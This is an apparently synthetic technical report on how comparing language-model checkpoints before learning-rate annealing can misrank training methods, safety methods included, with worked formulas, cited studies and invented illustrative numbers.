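# Unannealed checkpoints and the fair comparison of training methods, including safety methods

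## Learning rates, checkpoints and what a training comparison measures

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Much of what researchers know about training such models comes from comparisons in which they train one model with a change to the procedure and another without it, then measure both. The change may be a new rule for updating the model, a filter on the training data, or a step meant to remove dangerous knowledge. Any such deliberate change is a *training intervention*, and each run in the comparison is an *arm*.

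The result of a training comparison depends on when researchers measure the models. Developers usually shrink a model's updates to almost nothing towards the end of training. A checkpoint saved before then scores worse than the finished model would, and the shortfall may differ between the two methods being compared. Comparing such checkpoints can therefore exaggerate the difference between the methods, hide it, or put the wrong method ahead.

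### Loss, gradient steps and optimizers

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The *loss* is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. A loss of 3.0 means the correct token typically received a probability of about 5 per cent. Researchers prefer to measure loss on held-out text, which the model was not trained on. Some instead report perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which is about 20 for a loss of 3.0.

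Training lowers the loss through a very large number of small corrections. At each step the software takes a batch of text, computes the gradient of the loss (the direction in which a change of the parameters would raise the loss fastest) and moves the parameters the opposite way. Loshchilov and Hutter (2016), in *SGDR*, write the step as

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta_t \nabla f_t(x_t)$$

where $x_t$ stands for all the model's parameters at step $t$ and $f_t$ for the loss on that batch. The factor $\eta_t$ is the *learning rate*. It sets how far the parameters move for a given gradient. Since a batch is only a small sample of the data, the gradient is noisy. A high rate covers ground quickly but keeps the parameters jittering, which is roughly why lowering it late in training brings the loss down. A low rate from the start would make progress too slow.

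An *optimizer* is the rule that turns gradients into steps. The equation above is the simplest one. The usual choice for language models is AdamW, which keeps two running averages for every parameter. Apart from a correction that matters only at the start, Xu (2026), in *Survey of Optimizers*, gives a rule equivalent to

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,(g_t - m_{t-1}), \qquad v_t = v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,(g_t^2 - v_{t-1})$$

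$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t\left(\lambda w_t + \frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon}\right)$$

Here $w_t$ is the parameter, $g_t$ its gradient, $\lambda$ a weight-decay coefficient that pulls the parameter towards zero, and $\epsilon$ a small constant that prevents division by zero. The averages $m_t$ and $v_t$ summarize recent steps of the run. An average with $\beta = 0.95$ reaches back about 20 steps. The learning rate multiplies both the gradient term and the pull towards zero, so lowering it weakens both.

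A *checkpoint* is a copy of the model saved during training, usually along with the optimizer's averages so that the run can resume. Two checkpoints trained on the same text can still differ in *schedule state*, which consists of the current learning rate, how far it has decayed, and the optimizer's averages.

### Schedules and their horizons

A learning-rate *schedule* sets the learning rate $\eta_t$ for every step. Most schedules start with a warmup, in which the rate rises from near zero to its peak. *Annealing*, also called decay or cooldown, is the lowering of the rate towards zero at the end of the schedule. The *horizon* is the total training length the developers planned the schedule for.

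Loshchilov and Hutter introduced the cosine schedule, originally with periodic restarts. Language-model developers generally use a single descent:

$$\eta_t = \eta_{\min} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min})\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

The count $t$ starts after warmup, and $T$ is the horizon. Since $t$ appears only as the fraction $t/T$, changing the horizon changes the rate at every step after the first, as Xu points out. Two runs with $\eta_{\min} = 0$, one with horizon $T$ and the other with horizon $T/2$, illustrate the effect.

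| Steps completed | Rate under horizon $T$ (share of peak) | Rate under horizon $T/2$ (share of peak) |
|---|---|---|
| $T/8$ | 96% | 85% |
| $T/4$ | 85% | 50% |
| $3T/8$ | 69% | 15% |
| $T/2$ | 50% | 0% |

At $T/2$ both runs have processed the same amount of text. The shorter run has finished, while the longer one is still training at half the peak learning rate. The longer run's learning rate, summed over all steps so far, is also about 1.6 times the shorter run's. So the longer run's checkpoint at $T/2$ is not equivalent to the endpoint of a run planned for half the length, however it is evaluated.

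An *annealed endpoint* is the final model from a run whose schedule the developers planned for exactly that length. An *unannealed checkpoint* is any model saved while the learning rate is still high, before annealing has finished. The halfway point of a cosine run counts as unannealed, although the rate has already decayed somewhat. Measuring what cosine training can achieve at several lengths therefore requires training several models. *Anytime Pretraining* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tunes a separate cosine run for each length and joins the final losses into what it calls the cosine envelope. A single long run provides only the last point on that envelope.

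The warmup-stable-decay schedule (WSD) avoids much of this expense. *MiniCPM* (2024), a report on a family of small language models, gave the schedule its name, and *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) examines the same design as "constant learning rate with cooldown". With $W$ warmup steps, $N$ steps in all and a cooldown of $K$ steps, the rate at step $n$ is

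$$\eta_n = \begin{cases} \eta_{\max}\, n/W & n < W \\ \eta_{\max} & W \le n \le N-K \\ \eta_{\max}\, f(n) & n > N-K \end{cases}$$

where $f$ falls from one to zero or close to it. In the linear version $f(n) = (N-n)/K$. The cooldown commonly takes 10 to 20 per cent of the steps. Before it begins, the total length $N$ has no influence on the rate at all. A developer can thus keep one long run at the constant rate and start a short annealing run, a *cooldown branch*, from any checkpoint where an endpoint is wanted. Each branch costs its own $K$ steps, and a developer who wants to train further goes back to the checkpoint from before the cooldown.

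Current model builders choose WSD partly for this reason. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) criticizes cosine schedules because an intermediate checkpoint "has already undergone partial decay", which is awkward when the final token budget may change and developers must compare checkpoints at several scales. Checkpoints from WSD's constant-learning-rate phase share a well-defined schedule state, but they are not finished models because they have not been annealed.

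### Two forms of the confound

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) notes that when a cosine schedule is set for 130 billion tokens, the losses at much smaller token counts overestimate the loss of a model whose schedule matched the smaller count. Let $U$ be the loss at the unannealed checkpoint, $E$ the loss of an annealed endpoint at the same token count, and $d = U - E$ the excess. For two arms A and B, the quantity of interest is $E_A - E_B$.

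**Mismatched schedule states.** The arms differ in the intervention and also in where they stand in their schedules. Suppose that A is a finished run and B is an intermediate checkpoint from a longer one. The observed difference is then

$$E_A - U_B = (E_A - E_B) - d_B$$

and the whole of B's excess counts in A's favour. Take some invented numbers: A would end at 3.02 and B at 3.00, so that A is slightly worse, while B's excess is 0.10. The comparison then sets 3.02 against 3.10, and A seems to win comfortably.

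Such a mismatch can arise from a setting that nobody considers part of the experiment. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025), which studies models that produce text by filling in and revising masked tokens, documents an example. For some of the 0.5-billion-parameter runs, the researchers set no maximum number of steps, so the training software derived a schedule of 20,345,053 steps from its default token budget. For others, they set the maximum to 2,000. At step 2,000, the learning rate on the long schedule is still warming up, at about a tenth of its peak, while the rate on the short schedule has finished decaying to a hundredth of its peak. The researchers warn that the two kinds of checkpoint "are not interchangeable", and they used the long schedule for both arms of their main comparison.

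**A shared but unfinished schedule.** Putting both arms on one schedule and comparing them at the same step removes the mismatch. It does not follow that the difference at that step is the final one. With both arms unannealed, the observed difference is

$$U_A - U_B = (E_A - E_B) + (d_A - d_B)$$

The excesses cancel only if annealing would improve both arms equally. In the invented example, suppose A's excess is 0.07 while B's remains 0.10. A's checkpoint is then at 3.09 and B's at 3.10, so the worse method leads again, even though both arms had the same learning rate at every step. An intervention that affects the size or noise of the updates could plausibly change $d$. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) warn against judging optimizers at intermediate checkpoints because rankings can flip during decay.

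Giving both arms the same schedule ensures that neither has the more favourable schedule state, but it does not change $d_A - d_B$. Dadsetan, Rosati and Rudzicz (2026), who propose a new optimizer in *ZEMA*, note that their mid-schedule values are not those of shorter, fully annealed runs. They add that the comparison between arms at each checkpoint "is unaffected, since both share the schedule". This is correct about a schedule mismatch, but they also caution that which optimizer is ahead depends on where training stops. The larger runs in *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* are an extreme example. Both 8-billion-parameter arms followed the same 20,000-step cosine schedule and stopped at step 2,000, when the learning rate was still at 98 per cent of its peak and almost none of the annealing had happened.

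Apart from the effect of annealing, an early difference may not be the final one, because the arms still have more text to train on and one method may learn faster at first. A cooldown branch from each arm would remove the term $d_A - d_B$ and give a fair comparison at that token count, but it would not show which arm leads after ten times as much text.

### Why "better" needs a budget

The usual yardstick for training length comes from the same work by Hoffmann and colleagues. The computation needed to train a model of $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens is approximately

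$$C \approx 6ND$$

floating-point operations, so that a fixed amount of compute can buy a large model trained briefly or a smaller one trained for longer. From more than 400 training runs they estimated that the two quantities should grow in equal proportion. Their estimate for a model of 1 billion parameters is 20.2 billion tokens, and they trained their own demonstration model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. Both come to about 20 tokens per parameter. The *Chinchilla ratio* expresses training length as a multiple of this amount. A model with 130 million parameters thus reaches 1× Chinchilla at 2.6 billion tokens and 8× at 20.8 billion, although papers differ on which parameters they count; Wen and colleagues leave out the embeddings, the table that maps tokens to vectors.

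The figure of 20 tokens per parameter is better treated as a unit than as a law. *MiniCPM*, using WSD, found an average optimum of 192. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 is optimal only for minimizing training loss at a fixed training budget. Developers deliberately train small models far beyond it because small models take less compute to run afterwards. A comparison of annealed endpoints at 1× Chinchilla may therefore be fair but still come from a regime in which nobody intends to use the method.

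Missing annealing is not always the main reason that training results disagree, as the history of the ratio shows. An earlier scaling law, by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, had recommended much larger models trained on relatively little text. Hoffmann and colleagues suggested that this was partly because the losses came from a schedule planned for far longer training. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* by reproducing the earlier law. The relevant runs had completed less than 1.5 per cent of their cosine decay. Matching the decay to each budget lowered the loss substantially, but the exponent that relates the best model size to compute fell only from about 0.60 to 0.57, while Hoffmann and colleagues had found 0.50. Most of the disagreement arose because the earlier work had left out the computation for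 the model's last layer, used a warmup too long for small models, and not tuned the optimizer settings. Missing annealing had distorted the losses without much changing the conclusion, as one would expect if the excess loss was similar across the model sizes. That would have to be checked separately in any other comparison.

The best settings also depend on the training budget. For AdamW with a cosine schedule on a 125-million-parameter model, *Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization* (2026) reports a best peak learning rate of 0.008 at 1×, 2× and 4× Chinchilla, and of 0.004 at 8×. *WSqD* (2026) notes that the best peak rate for WSD also varies with the length of the run. An arm whose settings come from short runs may therefore do worse in a long comparison for reasons unrelated to the intervention.

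Tokens are only one of five resources on which Xu says an optimizer might win or lose. The others are gradient evaluations, floating-point operations, wall-clock time and memory. A method that needs 20 per cent fewer tokens but takes 5 per cent longer per step saves only 16 per cent of the time. "A is better than B" is therefore shorthand for a claim that specifies the model size, the number of tokens, the resource held equal and the schedule on which each arm reached its endpoint.

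### Why safety claims are in the same position

Claims about safety measures in training have the same structure. They also compare arms, whether the claim is that filtering the data left a model ignorant of some hazardous subject or that one safeguard survives further training better than another. The equations above still apply if one replaces the loss with, say, the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, but the sign of $d$ is no longer known beforehand. Developers anneal to lower the loss, and there is no general reason why annealing should also move refusals in a particular direction.

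Many safety interventions add a short training run to an already trained model. Schedule state can therefore affect a comparison of these methods through both the starting checkpoint and the added run. For claims of tamper resistance, the stated attack budget should also include the attacker's learning rate and number of steps. Researchers have measured the problem directly for optimizers but seldom for safety methods, where the argument rests mainly on the comparisons having the same structure as those between optimizers. This shows that the error is possible, but not its size or direction.

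## How lowering the learning rate changes a checkpoint's loss

Whether two arms have the same excess loss $d$ before annealing depends on where the excess comes from. *MiniCPM* provides some evidence about the source. In its WSD runs, the parameters moved a long way during the constant-rate phase while the loss fell slowly. Once the decay began, the parameters moved much less and the loss fell faster. Successive gradients during the decay also pointed mostly in similar directions, which suggests that much of the earlier movement was back and forth.

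### Bouncing across a valley

A loss with only two parameters is enough to produce this behaviour:

$$L(x,y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma x^2 - y$$

In the $x$ direction the loss rises steeply on both sides of zero, with curvature $\gamma$. In the $y$ direction it slopes gently downwards. At learning rate $\eta$, each gradient step increases $y$ by $\eta$ and changes $x$ to

$$x_{k+1} = (1-\eta\gamma)\,x_k + \eta g_k$$

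where $g_k$ is the random error that comes from computing the gradient on a small batch, with variance $\sigma^2$. The first term pulls $x$ back towards the valley floor and the second knocks it away again. The two soon balance. From then on, provided $\eta\gamma$ is small, the displacement adds on average

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma x^2\right] \approx \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{4}$$

to the loss.

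After $k$ steps, moving along $y$ has lowered the loss by $\eta k$, and later changes to the learning rate do not undo this. Noise in $x$ adds $\eta\sigma^2/4$ to the loss, which does not accumulate because it depends on the current rate. The curvature $\gamma$ does not appear in this term because a steeper valley confines $x$ more tightly but makes each displacement raise the loss more. If the rate halves, the term also halves within roughly $1/(\eta\gamma)$ steps, which is quick when the valley is steep. Keeping the rate high for most of the run and lowering it near the end therefore gives a lower final loss.

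Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, use an example of this kind to introduce their conjecture that the loss surface of a language model in pretraining resembles a river valley. The river is a curve along which the gradient points in the flattest direction, and steep hillsides rise from it in every other direction. The loss then has a river component, which depends on how far downstream the model has travelled, and a hill component, which depends on its height above the river. For a constant learning rate, they prove that a model with $d$ parameters travels a distance of about $\eta k$ downstream and has an expected hill component of about $(d-1)\eta\sigma^2/2$. (This is twice what the calculation above gives for $d-1$ steep directions, but only the proportionality to $\eta$ and $\sigma^2$ matters for the argument.) During the decay, the bound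 on the hill component shrinks along with the learning rate while the model continues a little further downstream.

The proofs assume that the river bends slowly and, in the noisy case, that it is straight, with noise only across the valley. They also assume plain gradient descent on noisy batches, whereas nearly all language models are trained with AdamW or something more elaborate. So the theorems show that a valley of this shape would produce the WSD loss curve, but whether real models train in such a valley has to be tested by experiment.

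Wen and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model at a constant learning rate and took checkpoints at 20 and 25 billion tokens. They measured the loss of weighted averages of the two checkpoints' parameters, which lie on the straight line between them. The loss dipped in the middle, as it should if the checkpoints lie on opposite sides of a valley. When they instead decayed the rate between 20 and 25 billion tokens, the loss fell smoothly along the line from the first checkpoint to the second. Belloni, Noci and Orvieto (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay*, found the same two patterns in a language model of 160 million parameters and, more surprisingly, in an image classifier with only 334,000.

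Wen and colleagues suggest that a language model's loss has this shape because some tokens are easier to predict than others. When only one continuation is right, as with many facts, large steps simply make the model more confident, but when many are possible, the model has to match a distribution and large steps overshoot. They tested this on an artificial language in which each city has its own distribution of residents' names. The decay helped most for the cities with the most varied names (a rank correlation of 0.39 between the improvement and the entropy of the names), and for the predictable cities the annealed model was slightly worse than the one kept at a constant rate. Annealing may therefore improve some abilities much more than others. The image classifier doesn't predict tokens, so this cannot be the only cause of the shape.

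Belloni and colleagues also discuss a rival explanation from Schaipp and colleagues, who found that a standard bound from convex optimization has nearly the same shape as the WSD loss curve, without any assumption about rivers. Belloni and colleagues checked a weak form of the convexity this explanation needs and found it held at almost every point they sampled. The choice between the two explanations matters little for comparing checkpoints, because in both, the falling learning rate causes the late drop in loss.

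The curvature also changes as the learning rate falls. It rose about tenfold during the decay in *MiniCPM*, and Belloni and colleagues saw it rise in both of their networks. Smaller steps seem to let the model enter narrow regions that it could not follow before. This report uses *removable noise* for the part of the loss that annealing eliminates, but some of that reduction probably comes from late learning and not just from the end of the bouncing.

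### What a cooldown leaves behind

Annealing to zero does not make every run arrive at the same place. Dremov, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, started many cooldowns from a single checkpoint of a 210-million-parameter model, using the same text in different orders. For each cooldown shape they averaged the parameters of the resulting models $m_i$ to obtain a mean model $\bar m$. They compared this with a reference model $m^*$, an average of models that had trained for longer on the same data. The average shortfall then splits into two parts:

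$$\mathbb{E}_i[L(m_i)] - L(m^*) = \underbrace{L(\bar m) - L(m^*)}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_i[L(m_i)] - L(\bar m)}_{\text{variance}}$$

The variance is the extra loss that individual models have because they are scattered around their mean. The bias is the excess loss that remains even at the mean. In the valley picture, variance corresponds roughly to height on the hillside, and bias to the distance left to travel downstream.

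All the cooldowns took the last 20 per cent of training and ended at a learning rate of zero, but their shapes traded bias against variance differently. One family of shapes first cut the rate to a chosen fraction of its constant value and then lowered it linearly. The lower the starting fraction, the smaller the variance and the larger the bias. Starting at 70 per cent gave the smallest sum of the two, and a square-root curve that follows almost the same path did about equally well. Dremov and colleagues attribute the trade-off to individual optimizer steps being almost at right angles to the direction of long-term improvement, so that a run cannot make progress without also taking large sideways steps.

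The optimizer's running averages mattered as much as the cooldown's shape. When Dremov and colleagues lengthened both of AdamW's averages during the cooldown, the worst shape did about as well as the best shape did with the usual settings. An annealed checkpoint's loss therefore depends on the particular cooldown used, and reaching a learning rate of zero is not enough to make two arms with different cooldowns comparable. The cooldown's starting point can also matter. In one of Wen and colleagues' small models, a cooldown that began just after a loss spike ended with a loss about 0.02 higher.

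### A formula for the loss at every step

The valley explains why annealing helps but does not say by how much. Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, fitted a formula that gives the validation loss at any step $s$ of a run:

$$L(s) = L_0 + A\,S_1^{-\alpha} - C\,S_2$$

$$S_1 = \sum_{i=1}^{s}\eta_i, \qquad S_2 = \sum_{k=1}^{s}\frac{1-\lambda^{s-k+1}}{1-\lambda}\,(\eta_{k-1}-\eta_k)$$

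$L_0$ is the loss that would remain after unlimited training at a constant rate. $S_1$, the *forward area*, is the sum of all the learning rates $\eta_i$ so far, and the constants $A$ and $\alpha$ determine how quickly the loss falls as that sum grows. $S_2$, the *annealing area*, adds up every reduction of the rate, $\eta_{k-1}-\eta_k$, and $C$ converts the total into a reduction of the loss. The fraction in front of each reduction starts at one and grows as training continues, so the effect builds up gradually. The constant $\lambda$ is slightly below one. With $\lambda = 0.999$, the value the researchers used throughout, a cut takes effect over roughly the next 1,000 steps.

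They included $\lambda$ because, when they lowered the rate and then raised it again, the loss kept falling for a while after the rate started to rise. AdamW's running average of squared gradients did not cause this delay, since changing the average's length left the curves almost identical. They leave the cause open. The two-parameter example gives a reason to expect some delay, because $x$ needs time to settle after the rate drops.

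For two runs on the same number of tokens, one with areas $S_1$ and $S_2$ and the other with $S_1'$ and $S_2'$, the predicted difference is

$$L - L' = A\left(S_1^{-\alpha} - S_1'^{-\alpha}\right) - C\,(S_2 - S_2')$$

Decay lowers the predicted loss by increasing the annealing area, but it also makes the later steps smaller, which reduces the forward area and raises the predicted loss. For a 594-million-parameter model with a peak rate of 0.0002, Tissue and colleagues fitted $L_0 = 2.628$, $A = 0.429$, $\alpha = 0.550$ and $C = 0.411$. These values give the following predictions when the warmup is counted at the peak rate, as Tissue and colleagues count it.

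| Schedule | Loss after 20,000 steps | Loss after 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, no decay | 2.828 | 2.711 |
| Cosine decay to zero | 2.840 | 2.667 |
| Constant rate, linear cooldown over the last fifth | 2.778 | 2.637 |

At 20,000 steps, the run with the cooldown ends with a loss 0.050 lower than the constant run, although both have the same model, data and token count. The annealing term lowers the loss by 0.062, and the lost forward area raises it by 0.012. Cosine decay is worse than a constant rate at this length because it halves the forward area while the loss is still falling quickly, but it is clearly better in the longer run. Tissue and colleagues observed the same reversal between short and long runs. So the excess loss of an unannealed checkpoint also depends on which annealed endpoint it is compared with.

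After fitting the formula to runs of 20,000 steps, Tissue and colleagues predicted the loss curves of 60,000-step runs on other schedules with an average error of about 0.2 per cent. At a loss of 2.7, that is an error of more than 0.005, and many competing training methods differ by little more than that. *Scaling and Transferability of Annealing Strategies in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fitted a related formula to cosine runs and predicted WSD runs with errors of 0.4 to 0.8 per cent. Such formulas are accurate enough to estimate the size of the annealing effect, but they are a poor substitute for annealing when two methods have similar losses.

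Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, improved the annealing term. They found that after a sudden cut in the learning rate, the extra reduction in loss grows quickly at first and then more and more slowly, following a power law. Accounting for this lowered the average prediction error for a 100-million-parameter model from 0.0068 to 0.0038. They also derived a formula of nearly the same form for gradient descent on a simple bowl-shaped loss. In that formula, the annealing term's coefficient is the number of parameters times a quarter of the average gradient-noise variance, which agrees with the $\eta\sigma^2/4$ of the two-parameter example.

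This result means that the annealing gain can differ between training setups. Tissue and colleagues state their law for a fixed model size, dataset, batch size and peak rate, and when they extended it to several model sizes, they had to let the annealing gain grow with model size. A researcher who fits the formula to one arm of a comparison therefore can't assume that the same $C$ applies to the other.

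### How the better arm can look worse

Suppose two arms have trained on the same tokens at the same constant rate. The numbers are invented.

| | Loss after annealing | Removable noise | Loss before annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm A | 3.00 | 0.10 | 3.10 |
| Arm B | 3.03 | 0.04 | 3.07 |

Before annealing, B's loss is 0.03 lower than A's, but afterwards A's is 0.03 lower than B's. A had already made more lasting progress, but its loss also included more of the excess that annealing removes. A researcher who compared only the constant-rate checkpoints would therefore choose the wrong method.

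If $\Delta E = E_A - E_B$ is the difference at the endpoints and $\Delta d = d_A - d_B$ the difference in removable noise, the unannealed checkpoints show $\Delta E + \Delta d$. The ranks flip when the two terms have opposite signs and

$$|\Delta d| > |\Delta E|$$

Here $\Delta E$ is $-0.03$ and $\Delta d$ is $+0.06$. With opposite signs and a smaller $\Delta d$, the right arm would lead by too little. With equal signs it would lead by too much. (Strictly, $d$ is the removable noise less the forward progress that the cooldown gives up, a small correction in the calculation above.)

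Partial decay only partly corrects the comparison. If the noise is proportional to the learning rate, as in the valley model, then at a fraction $r$ of the peak rate arm A has a loss of $3.00 + 0.10r$ and arm B a loss of $3.03 + 0.04r$. The two losses are equal at half the peak rate. At 40 per cent of the peak, A's loss is lower by only 0.006, compared with 0.03 after full decay.

Late in a run, when the loss curve is flat, a small difference in noise can equal many steps of training. Suppose, using the constants of Tissue and colleagues again, that one arm has 10 per cent more removable noise than the cooldown in the earlier table would eliminate. To make up the difference at a constant learning rate, that arm would need about 6 per cent more steps if the comparison is made at 20,000 steps, and about 20 per cent more at 100,000. A loss difference of less than 0.01, which annealing would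 have erased, could then be mistaken for a substantial reduction in the training needed.

Dremov and colleagues measured a reversal of this type when they compared cooldown shapes. Among individual models, the square-root shape beat shapes that keep the learning rate high for longer. When they averaged several models for each shape, which removes much of the remaining variance, the high-rate shapes did better, because they had made more progress that the variance had hidden.

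Loss curves may also cross because one method learns faster at first, so a crossing alone is not evidence of this mechanism. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) describes tuning runs of an image classifier in which it was easy to find curves that crossed several times, even among the dozen best.

### Which interventions change the removable noise

Comparing unannealed checkpoints could misrank training settings, most obviously the learning rate. In theory, a run with a higher peak rate makes more progress along the flat directions of the loss surface but oscillates more across the steep ones, so its loss looks worse before annealing than it will afterwards. Tuning the rate on unannealed losses should therefore favour values that are too low. The measured results are mixed. In *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025), annealing did not change the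 best learning rate. In *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026), it sometimes changed the ranking of warmup lengths, in favour of longer ones.

Increasing the batch size also reduces gradient noise, because averaging over more examples reduces random error. The noise depends on the ratio of learning rate to batch size. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, tested this by changing one or both partway through training. Dividing the learning rate by 16, multiplying the batch size by 16, and dividing the rate by four while multiplying the batch size by four produced nearly identical loss curves. Dividing the rate by four without changing the batch size produced a visibly different curve. A developer who increases the batch size late in training therefore partly anneals the model without changing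 the learning rate, and a comparison that matches only learning rates won't account for this.

A new optimizer changes how gradient noise becomes parameter noise. AdamW rescales each parameter's step separately, while other optimizers rescale whole matrices. Batch size also matters because, as Xu points out, a running average with the same $\beta$ covers more text when the batches are larger. Some improvements may also work mainly by permitting a higher learning rate. According to *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026), most of momentum's benefit comes from this when the river is flat and nearly straight. Such a method's benefit would remain partly hidden until the rate came down.

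The argument for weight decay is more indirect. In layers followed by normalization, only the direction of the weights matters, and a step of a given length turns a small weight vector further than a large one. Stronger weight decay shrinks the weights, so it can act like a higher learning rate even though the nominal schedule is unchanged. *Puro-2B* (2026), a report on training a small language model on consumer graphics cards, therefore applies the formula of Luo and colleagues to an effective learning rate as well as to the nominal one. None of this establishes how much weight decay changes the annealing gain in a typical comparison.

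Averaging the parameters of several checkpoints cancels part of the bouncing, so averaged weights in one arm of a comparison contain less of this noise than unaveraged weights in another. The dip in loss that Wen and colleagues found between two constant-rate checkpoints is the simplest case of this effect.

Changes to the training data may also affect how much a model gains from annealing, although the evidence is weaker. If unpredictable text creates the steep hillsides, filtering out much of it should change that gain. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026), which studies models trained on text and captioned images, needed an annealing term that varies with the mix of the two. It also found that annealing narrowed the gap between two model designs without reversing it. Safety filters change the mix of training text too, but none of the experiments here measured refusals or hazardous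 knowledge. In the artificial language of cities and names, annealing lowered the average loss but made the most predictable answers slightly worse, which gives some reason for caution about using loss as a guide to either.

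## Choosing the budget and the endpoint

Annealing both arms removes the excess loss, but researchers still have to decide how long each run should be, what unit to measure that length in, and how low the final learning rate should be. A careless choice can produce a difference as large as many of the improvements from new training methods.

### What to hold equal

Researchers usually measure the training budget in steps, tokens, floating-point operations (FLOPs) or wall-clock time. Two arms that match in one of these units often differ in the others.

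Two arms trained for the same number of steps can use different amounts of time and data. An optimizer that does extra arithmetic takes longer per step, and an arm with twice the batch size reads twice as much text. "Longer training" is also ambiguous, because it can mean more steps or larger batches. In *Straight to Zero*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) gave a 610-million-parameter model more text in both ways. The best peak learning rate fell or stayed about the same when they added steps, but rose when they kept the number of steps fixed and enlarged the batches.

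Tokens are a sensible unit for the budget when every method does about the same amount of computation per token. Wen and colleagues used them in their optimizer benchmark because a good implementation can keep the extra computation of the newer optimizers below 10 per cent. That overhead hardly matters for a 1.4-times speedup, but it could cancel a 1.1-times speedup. Token counts are more misleading for methods that choose their own training examples. For example, selective backprop computes the loss on a large pool of examples and trains only on those with the highest loss. Counting only the tokens it trains on leaves out the computation used to score the rest.

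FLOPs include that work, but *No Train No Gain* (Kaddour, Key and colleagues, 2023) points out that they don't account for memory access, communication between chips, or whether the operations can run in parallel. The formula $6ND$ is also approximate. It omits part of the computation for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones. Including that part would have added 10 to 21 per cent for the models Porian and colleagues trained.

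Wall-clock time is closest to what a developer pays for, but it depends on the machine, and even on one machine it varies with background processes and clock rate. Kaddour and colleagues propose *reference system time*, which is the average time per step on a fixed reference machine multiplied by the number of steps in the run, wherever the run took place. This makes results from shared clusters comparable, although a method that suits different hardware might rank differently on that hardware.

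### When the schedule and the clock disagree

Kaddour and colleagues also describe an error that occurs when the schedule is set in one unit and the comparison is made in another. Suppose a baseline takes one second per step and a new method takes 0.8 seconds. Researchers schedule the learning rate for both over 100,000 steps but compare them after 80,000 seconds, when the new method finishes. The baseline is then at step 80,000. Its learning rate is still about 10 per cent of the peak under cosine decay to zero and 20 per cent under linear decay. Under WSD with a cooldown over the last fifth of the steps, the learning rate has not begun to fall.

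Suppose that in the WSD case the new method finishes at a loss of 3.15 and the baseline's checkpoint is at 3.20. If the researchers had planned the baseline's schedule for 80,000 steps, it would have finished at 3.14 in the same time. The new method is therefore slightly worse, though comparing it with the checkpoint makes it look clearly better. If the new method had been slower per step, the same mistake would have made it look worse than it was.

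Waiting until both runs have finished helps, but the result can still be misread. A new method that exactly matches the baseline's final loss in 80 per cent of the time does save time, but if it only comes close, a baseline with a shorter schedule might have come just as close in the same time. Kaddour and colleagues found this kind of mismatched comparison in the original papers on four of the methods they retested, and most of the gains vanished against a fully annealed baseline. Their rule is that the learning rate must decay in the same unit that defines the budget, so if each arm gets 24 hours, the schedule should be measured in hours.

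A safety intervention could cause the same mismatch. Suppose developers plan a WSD run for one pass over a corpus, with the cooldown in the last tenth of the steps, but filter out a tenth of the text as hazardous in one arm. Unless someone resets the schedule, the filtered arm runs out of data just as its cooldown should begin. This example is hypothetical, but checking the final learning rate in each arm's log would be enough to rule out such a mismatch.

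### Turning a loss into a speedup

A loss difference of 0.03 means little by itself, so researchers often convert it into a *speedup*, the factor by which the baseline would need more data or compute to reach the same loss. For each model size, Wen and colleagues fit a curve to the final losses of AdamW runs of several lengths:

$$\hat L(D) = L_\infty + b\,D^{-p}$$

$D$ is the number of training tokens and $L_\infty$ the loss that would remain with unlimited data. If a new method reaches loss $L_m$ with $D_m$ tokens, they solve the equation for the number of tokens AdamW would need and divide by $D_m$:

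$$s = \frac{1}{D_m}\left(\frac{b}{L_m - L_\infty}\right)^{1/p}$$

Suppose the baseline curve is $2.5 + 1.2\,D^{-0.3}$, with $D$ in billions of tokens, and a new method reaches 3.075 at 10 billion. The baseline would end at 3.101 with the same data and would need 11.6 billion tokens to reach 3.075. The speedup is therefore about 1.16.

A researcher with only one baseline run, planned for 20 billion tokens, might instead look for the point where the baseline's loss falls below 3.075. Because the learning rate stays fairly high for most of that run, this might not happen until, say, 17 billion tokens, which suggests a speedup of 1.7. According to the curve, a baseline run planned for 17 billion tokens would have ended at a loss of 3.013. The intermediate checkpoint's loss is about 0.06 higher than that, which makes a saving of 14 per cent of the tokens look like a saving of 41 per cent.

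Speedups are sensitive to small errors in the loss even when every run is annealed. For a small change $\Delta L$,

$$\frac{\Delta s}{s} \approx \frac{\Delta L}{p\,(L_m - L_\infty)}$$

In the example, a loss difference of 0.01 corresponds to a speedup of about 6 per cent. Around 80 billion tokens, where the curve is flatter, it would correspond to about 10 per cent. Porian and colleagues estimate the random variation in loss at about 0.002 on one dataset and 0.01 on another, for losses near 3, so a measured speedup of a few per cent can be due to this variation. The fitted curve adds further uncertainty, because Wen and colleagues estimated its three constants from AdamW results at four data budgets for their 520-million-parameter model.

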